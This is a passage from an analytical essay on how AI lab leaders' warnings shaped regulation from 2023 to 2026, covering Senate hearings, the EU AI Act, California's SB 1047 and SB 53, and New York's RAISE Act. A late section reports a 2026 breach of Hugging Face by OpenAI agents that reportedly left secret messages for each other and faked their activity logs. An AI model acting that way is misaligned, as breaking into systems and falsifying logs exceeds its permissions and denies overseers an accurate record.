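They expected companies to adopt parts of the inspectorate voluntarily at first, and individual countries to make those parts compulsory later, but the essay gave no dates. They wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The essay gave no figure for the threshold. They thought the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies.

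This is hard to reconcile with part of Altman's testimony. When Blumenthal asked about independent laboratories that would publish scorecards for AI models, Altman called it a great idea and said independent audits were very important. They were discussing models already in use. OpenAI may have meant that such audits should be normal practice but not legally required. A legislator who had heard only the testimony would have expected OpenAI to accept more requirements.

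### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for research that underlies modern AI. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed, but that LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not.

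The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* proposed no law, agency or spending. That made it easy to sign, and Marcus's and IBM's disagreements with Altman two weeks earlier suggest that a longer text would have drawn fewer signatures. It also left governments with no request to accept or refuse. Its stated purpose was to open up discussion and make it widely known that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously.

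The sentence did well by that standard. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her State of the Union address that September, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in a speech in October. Both attributed it to experts in general, so it is hard to say how much the company heads' signatures added to those of Hinton and Bengio, who had less to gain. The company heads' signatures did make it harder to dismiss the concern as coming from people who did not understand the technology or resented the industry.

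### What Washington did with the requests

The White House acted first, securing voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on 21 July 2023. The companies promised to test models internally and with outside experts before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to publish what their models could and could not do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September.

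Altman's testimony cannot have started this process, because the talks were already under way. He said in his written statement that OpenAI had met the president and vice-president earlier that month and looked forward to working with the administration "to announce meaningful steps".

The commitments also added little to what OpenAI was already doing. OpenAI said it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, with outside experts looking for dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had checked whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. The commitments made such testing a public expectation for all seven companies, some of which had done less, but nobody could withhold a licence from a company that fell short.

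Blumenthal and Hawley came closest to proposing what Altman had asked for. In September 2023 they published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Developers would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents, and the body could audit companies that applied for a licence. The framework would also let people sue AI companies, as Hawley had suggested, and deny those companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post.

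Altman's request appears to have influenced the senators. He made a specific request in May, and the leaders of the same subcommittee made a similar proposal four months later. Days later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke in favour of licensing at a hearing. But the senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence, whereas Altman had told Hirono that he was not thinking of existing models. The framework remained an outline, and Congress did not enact it.

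Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, was meanwhile holding private forums on AI. Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang and others attended the first, on 13 September. Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised their hands when he asked whether government needed to play a part in regulating AI. The question was too broad to commit anyone to a specific policy. After nine forums, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024 that called for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research. The roadmap left safety legislation to the Senate's committees and did not propose a licensing agency.

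President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the only one of these measures to create a legal duty for the labs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make demands of industry for national defence. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

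Altman had told Ossoff that a computing threshold would be the easiest option, though many researchers had recommended one too. Biden set the threshold at about five times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outside estimates give for GPT-4's training, so his order would not have covered the most capable model then on the market. The order also let companies release a model whatever the tests found, so an official who read an alarming report would have needed another law to act on it.

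Most of Altman's plan was therefore diluted or dropped. Congress never created the licensing agency. Government scientists wrote safety standards on the order's instructions, but companies did not have to follow them. The order required companies to report their own test results instead of undergoing independent audits. The protection for smaller developers survived because they fell below the thresholds. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty.

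Altman was only one influence on what happened and how far it went. A president can demand reports under an old law but needs Congress to create a licensing agency, and Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law that many of its members wanted. The outcome fits two explanations. The warnings may have helped put AI on the agenda and then met the usual obstacles to legislation or, less flatteringly, the companies may have gotten credit for requesting something they knew Congress would not pass. What OpenAI did where a binding law was likely to pass helps distinguish between the two.

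### The Bletchley summit

Britain responded more visibly to the talk of extinction. Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May 2023, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. Two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

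Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and several labs agreed that governments could examine new models before release. The participants commissioned the first of the international safety reports that Bengio has since led. None of this legally bound companies, and the summit did not create an inspectorate. But the announcement followed the meeting so soon that this is one of the better cases for direct influence by lab chiefs. Sunak also had reasons of his own, since he wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after leaving the EU.

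### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, long before ChatGPT. The draft ranked AI systems by what people used them for. Systems for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding whom to hire, would have to meet strict requirements on documentation, traceability and human oversight, and pass an assessment before sale. A general-purpose model did not fit this scheme, because it could both summarise a novel and screen job applicants. Lawmakers had to decide whether the duties should fall on the company that built the model or the one that used it for a high-risk purpose.

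Microsoft and Google wanted the duties to fall on the company that chose the risky use, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, an investigation for *TIME*. OpenAI's position was similar. Three of its employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and, according to the official record, were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that the three had not said what good regulation would look like.

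In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it conceded that customers could use the model for high-risk purposes. It asked for changes in four places.

OpenAI objected to the terms of a proposed exemption for general-purpose systems. A provider could escape the high-risk duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system anyway. OpenAI argued that this would reward companies for not looking into misuse, since a company that investigated would lose its exemption. It suggested exempting providers that forbade high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The objection is a good one, but OpenAI's solution would have let a provider keep its exemption while knowing of serious misuse,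 as long as its countermeasures were "reasonable".

Members of the European Parliament had also proposed classifying as high-risk any system that produced text people could mistake for human writing. That would have covered GPT-3 and nearly any other competent language model. OpenAI wanted to delete the clause and rely on a separate article that required companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI.

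The other two requests were narrower. The draft required a new assessment whenever a provider substantially modified a high-risk system, and OpenAI wanted an exception for changes that made a system safer, so that providers could make fixes without waiting. If such a change proved harmful, the provider would have to undo it. OpenAI also wanted the high-risk categories for employment and education to exclude minor uses, such as drafting a job advertisement or suggesting exam questions for a teacher to edit. It agreed that AI that made hiring decisions should count as high-risk.

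Altman made the disagreement public in May 2023, the same month as his Senate testimony. He told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. Lawmakers were still negotiating the text and could hardly ignore the possible loss of ChatGPT, even though his warning was not quite a threat.

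On 14 June the Parliament adopted its version of the Act, which omitted the clause on text that passes for human and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It created a category of "foundation models", large models trained on large amounts of data, and gave them fewer duties. Perrigo published the lobbying documents six days later. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. An exemption for systems that only assist human decisions had also appeared since OpenAI raised its concerns.

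The documents show what OpenAI wanted and that the text moved in that direction, but not that OpenAI caused the change. Larger companies with more lobbyists had made similar arguments, and lawmakers were rewriting this part of the Act anyway after ChatGPT's arrival surprised them, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The Parliament's version was also stricter in one respect than the Commission's original, which had no duties specifically for such models.

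### Whether the two positions conflict

OpenAI told *TIME* that it had written the white paper at the request of EU policymakers, to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely. It said the Act had changed considerably since then and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson added that the company had supported the late addition of a separate category for foundation models.

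OpenAI was arguably consistent when it opposed an EU label for GPT-3 in 2022 and asked for a licence for much more powerful models in 2023. The label would have applied regardless of a model's capability and brought duties designed for products with one known use, whereas Altman's licence depended on capability. *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman co-wrote, openly called for strict rules above a high threshold and light ones below it. Somebody who believes that the danger lies in future systems would draw the line roughly there.

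The case is weaker on manipulation. Altman told Hawley that models' ability to persuade people and spread disinformation was among his greatest concerns, and that he was worried about the 2024 election. He told Ossoff that the power to influence people's beliefs would be a good threshold for licensing. Yet eight months earlier, OpenAI had asked the EU to drop a clause aimed at a closely related danger, deceptive text, and to rely on labels. Labels may well be the better remedy, but it is hard to see why persuasion would justify licensing a model in the United States and nothing stricter than a label in Europe, unless Altman had changed his mind in between.

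Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained more broadly that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, then refused when someone offered to make those measures the legal minimum. His complaint fairly describes the company's overall preference, which was to keep its existing products out of the strictest category, but it is a little unfair to the white paper, in which OpenAI proposed writing periodic checks for misuse into the law.

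OpenAI's two positions are compatible, but both put the heavy obligations on models it had not yet built. A company gives up little by supporting a strict rule until the rule applies to something it sells. A better test of OpenAI's support would come when its models approached the capabilities Altman had described. In May 2025, when OpenAI was selling far more capable models, he went back on the licensing request in testimony to another Senate committee.

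### The Act's duties for general-purpose models

The lobbying continued until the negotiations ended. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had argued that strict rules would keep them from catching up with American companies. Negotiators reached a compromise that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

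Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of Biden's threshold and low enough to cover GPT-4.

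The EU rules do not require a company to get permission before releasing a model, as the licence Altman requested would have, but they go well beyond a transparency law. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk and take a model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Altman had told Graham that a regulator should be able to take away a company's licence, and the power to withdraw a model comes close to that. The code of practice that explains how to comply also lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess.

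These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the Parliament. He complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post and urged the Commission's AI Office to use its powers more actively.

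The office has few people to do so. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Blumenthal had raised this problem in 2023, when he spoke of agencies without enough scientists. The office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

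The "high-risk" rules that OpenAI wanted to avoid are not yet in force. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into other regulated products. OpenAI's models are subject to enforceable duties in 2026 because lawmakers put them in a separate category. If lawmakers had classed them as high-risk, the duties would have been heavier but might also have been postponed.

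OpenAI has accepted the law but continued to press for lighter rules. In OpenAI's 2025 *EU Economic Blueprint*, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, Chris Lehane called on the EU to "reset and rethink" its approach to regulating AI. That July the company said it would sign the code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, OpenAI listed its safety tests and governance frameworks as evidence of its support for the code, and asked for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based".

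## State safety bills in California and New York

In February 2024, nine months after Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California. The bill did not propose a licence, but it had a real chance of becoming law within the year, and it would have bound OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in the state. The companies' responses are therefore better evidence of what they would accept than anything they had told Congress.

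### What SB 1047 required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Biden's executive order had also used the 10²⁶ threshold. A company that adapted someone else's covered model was covered only if it spent more than $10 million on the extra training.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and be able to shut it down promptly. The developer would also have had to write and publish a "safety and security protocol" describing how it would test for dangers, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, so companies that release open-weight models would not have had to switch off copies they could not recall.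 The shutdown duty also would not have covered a model that had copied itself onto outside computers, the case Altman had wanted to test for.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of this remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Another category, close to loss of control, covered an AI that acted with limited human oversight and did damage on the same scale through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it.

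The bill would have let a developer judge its own models, without a licence or advance approval from an official, and held it responsible for those judgements afterwards. From 2026 the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and a senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

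The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would be $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order before any harm had occurred. In judging whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", a court would consider how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with its rivals' plans.

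### What the companies wrote

On 21 August 2024, a week before the final votes, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Federal agencies have the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and he thought states would dilute it by competing for the same few specialists. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers might leave California. He said states could still legislate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

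OpenAI's preference for federal regulation was consistent with Altman's 2023 call for a federal agency. But the three bills in Congress that Kwon said OpenAI supported would not, as he described them, have imposed any duty on the company. He said one backed the federal AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources and one funded AI education. He also pointed to Biden's executive order, which the Republican Party had promised a month earlier to repeal.

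Wiener replied that OpenAI did not criticise any provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to state officials enforcing the safety plans and to the bill's new oversight board. He did not dispute the tests, the audits or the shutdown requirement. Altman himself had asked Congress for testing and independent audits above a high threshold. In *The Nation*, Lovely (2024) accused AI's leading industrialists of wanting regulation until someone tries to regulate them.

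In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. It wanted them to remove most of the state's power to sue before harm occurred and to drop a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic also asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, narrower protection for whistleblowers, and no identity checks on customers of large computing clusters.

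It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product had exposed many ambiguities. A regulator that fixed the details too early might lock the industry into poor practices. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules, but liability after the event deters a company only from harms that the company would survive and that a court could still punish, which excludes the worst forms of loss of control.

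Legislators adopted many of these changes in August. They dropped the proposed division and required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause harm. They also exempted people who spent less than $10 million adapting an open model, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that Anthropic now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He still had doubts about the audit rules and the power to seek court orders in advance. He agreed with OpenAI that AI safety rules might in theory be better made in Washington. But he thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away, and that Congress would not act in time.

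Elon Musk supported the bill with fewer reservations. According to Fortune (2024), he said it was "a tough call" that would upset some people, but he thought California should probably pass the bill. His own company, xAI, would probably have had to comply with it.

Google and Meta opposed the California bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta's Rob Sherman complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta was particularly concerned about open models, arguing that developers would stop releasing them if they could be held responsible for what other people did with the code.

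Investors objected more strongly than most of the labs. The start-up incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, suggesting that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The claim was based on a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing, and legislators removed the clause in August. The venture capital association NVCA (2024) warned that the bill would stifle innovation, although its main duties would have applied to a new company only after it spent $100 million training one model.

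### The votes and the veto

The legislature passed the bill despite this opposition. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final text by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day.

Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to cover. He wrote that a threshold based on cost and computing power might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how that is changing.

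Governor Newsom's veto gave OpenAI the result it wanted, but he disagreed with its central argument, at least in writing. He rejected the view that California had no part in regulating AI's implications for national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

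Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it in a separate statement. One of the eight was Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she had already told Wiener that she rarely gave the state legislature her views on its bills. Pressure from senior members of his own party may have mattered more to Newsom than letters from companies, though Pelosi and others echoed the industry's concerns about innovation.

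### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts what California should do. Its leaders included Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. The group's June 2025 report recommended an approach the group called "trust but verify", in which companies choose their own precautions, disclose them and let others check their claims. Wiener already had a modest bill under way, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would use the bill to put the group's recommendations into law.

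Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model they release, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

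The computing threshold is hard to reconcile with Newsom's veto message. He criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, then signed a law with the same threshold plus a revenue test that excludes even more developers. One possible explanation is that a badly chosen threshold does less harm when developers only have to disclose information. But that suggests he objected more to how much SB 1047 required of developers than to its threshold.

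SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no new liability for the damage a model does. The draft also became weaker as it advanced. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, and legislators dropped them. An analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee lists other cuts:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
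- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- Companies no longer had to publish assessments of the models they use internally, only to give the state confidential summaries.
- Some kinds of incident came to count only if they actually caused harm.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The late amendments weakened the whistleblower clause most. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes these amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so it might not cover an engineer on another team who discovered a danger by chance.

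Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, shortly before the final vote. It preferred federal rules but wrote that AI's advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for, since the state may accept federal incident reports in place of its own.

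### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

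Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. She signed only after legislators had agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, replaced the test based on training costs with the $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic had wanted to lengthen in California. It also created an office with permanent staff in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

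The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had fought the bill, and a political fund backed by the firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against its sponsor, Alex Bores. After Hochul narrowed it, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law but also asked for a federal standard. The New York law's main duties take effect on 1 January 2027, so in 2026 companies were still preparing. Illinois has since passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York.

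### The subpoenas

While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from its critics. It subpoenaed at least seven non-profits in 2025. One was Encode, a small organisation that had sponsored both of Wiener's bills. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home in August, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate people who supported the bill.

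Kwon replied publicly that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups that had taken Musk's side. Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode. Kwon added that it was routine for a deputy to deliver a subpoena, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only commented on how to align it with other standards.

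Asking who paid for a brief is normal in litigation, and Encode had chosen to take part. It is much less clear why OpenAI needed Encode's correspondence with legislators about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Whatever OpenAI intended, Encode, with only a handful of staff, had to find lawyers while campaigning for a bill that would regulate the company.

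### Why transparency passed and liability failed

The simplest explanation is that the companies would accept disclosure requirements but not liability. SB 53 resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024: a published plan that the company writes itself, penalties for misrepresenting or ignoring it, and 15 days to report an incident. Sixteen companies had promised to publish such plans at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so the law mostly made an existing promise enforceable. A law like this is what one would expect if the warnings had led to a bargain.

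But the bargain left out the harder incentives that Anthropic had called essential, such as stronger liability for catastrophes. In his letter to Newsom, Amodei warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 does punish a company for breaking its own plan, but a company can reduce that risk by promising little. Anthropic, the lab most favourable to regulation, thus later endorsed less than it had asked for.

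The companies' resistance also doesn't fully explain the outcome, because legislators in both states passed the stronger bill anyway and it was the governors who objected. Industry opinion seems to have mattered most at that last stage, when one official could sign the bill, demand changes or start again. The expert report is a serious alternative explanation for Newsom's change of mind. He had asked for evidence, the group supplied it, and Wiener based his new bill on the report. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, also supported the report's recommendations.

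The report drew more on the labs' test results than on their leaders' speeches. In a passage that Senator Scott Wiener's office quotes, the experts wrote that evidence of "loss of control concerns" had grown since their draft in March, and that the companies' own reporting revealed worrying jumps in capability. This is the clearest sign in either state that information from the labs contributed to a law. Altman's warnings are harder to find in the debate. When Newsom spoke in May 2024 of the need to respond to AI's inventors, he named Hinton, who had left Google and had no company's interests to protect.

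The companies' acceptance probably does more to explain which duties survived than why a law passed at all. An expert report supported transparency requirements, and the legislature had already voted for a bill that went further. The legislature had also voted for liability, but OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors and senior Democrats opposed it, and Anthropic supported it only hesitantly.

### SB 53 in force

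SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and by summer there was a first serious case under the law, the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local reported that the evaluation group METR found OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Yet the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

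This could happen because of how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, which seems closer to the faked logs. But deception counts only if it demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

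Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has a good case, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and did not require an injury. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. SB 1047's annual audits might have mattered more than its reporting rule, since an auditor could have examined the company's controls before the test.

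On 22 August OpenAI asked for California's SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI had opposed the law, though Kwon had denied this. Whether or not it had opposed SB 53, OpenAI had spent 2024 arguing that states should leave frontier safety to Washington, and it now wanted a state to do more. Altman had been warning of loss of control throughout that time, but the breach was new, so the reversal fits the theory of focusing events much better than it fits a slow effect of the warnings.

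Reform could go beyond changing the definition of an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November review of how California is putting the law into practice, argued that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates its own development. Cuéllar, who helped write both this review and the report behind SB 53, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the review's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves do not discredit their work, but they show that few people understand both the technology and the law, and that the labs can hire many of them.

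Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September without waiting for an amendment, and subpoenaed OpenAI soon afterwards, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November he sued the company. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI now has to defend its precautions in court, two years after Newsom vetoed the bill that would have defined reasonable care.

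## Washington's turn against AI safety rules in 2025

The federal government changed direction while California and New York were still working on their bills. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and three weeks later, on 11 February 2025, his vice-president, JD Vance, set out the new approach at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting.

### Vance on incumbents

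Vance began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not.

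Vance then asked who was demanding the most aggressive regulation. He said it was very often people who already had "an incumbent advantage in the market". When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he argued, political leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He named no company, but the description fitted OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two years earlier.

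A lab chief's warning carries weight because of his position, but Vance treated that position as a reason for distrust. His question about companies' motives is fair, but the answer can't show whether a danger is real, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. He also asked it only about companies that want more rules, though large companies that want fewer may be acting in their own interest too.

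*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance's concession that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". But a company that still wanted safety rules now had to explain why it wasn't just protecting its lead.

### OpenAI's request for relief from state laws

A month later, on 13 March, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane, who signed them, offered that companies would voluntarily give the federal government knowledge of their models and access to them in exchange for relief from state laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

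The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps by "reimagining" Biden's AI Safety Institute, and would give companies a single "front door" to the government. Officials would evaluate American and foreign models, coordinate technical standards and share classified intelligence about threats. Companies that took part would get protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. The company acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would require an act of Congress.

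In 2024 OpenAI argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models. In 2025 it wanted the federal government to shield companies from state regulation under a "purely voluntary" arrangement. Companies that stayed out would presumably have remained subject to state law, which gave them some incentive to join, but the proposal did not require any lab to pass a test or accept an audit.

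OpenAI also warned in the proposal that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, and that state laws would help it because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. This was a version of Altman's warning about concentrated power, with China as the country that might dominate. In the section on state laws, OpenAI also mentioned cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and espionage, but not loss of control.

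Other companies made similar requests. TechTarget reported that Google asked for federal policy to "preempt a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, and Just Security found that preemption was a common theme in the submissions it compared. Anthropic's submission focused on government testing of models for national security dangers and on tighter chip export controls.

The administration adopted something close to part of OpenAI's plan. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made it the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing, and told it to look for back doors in foreign models. The resemblance suggests a bargain, although other companies had also wanted to keep the institute. The companies did not get preemption, which only Congress could provide.

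### Altman's answer on government approval

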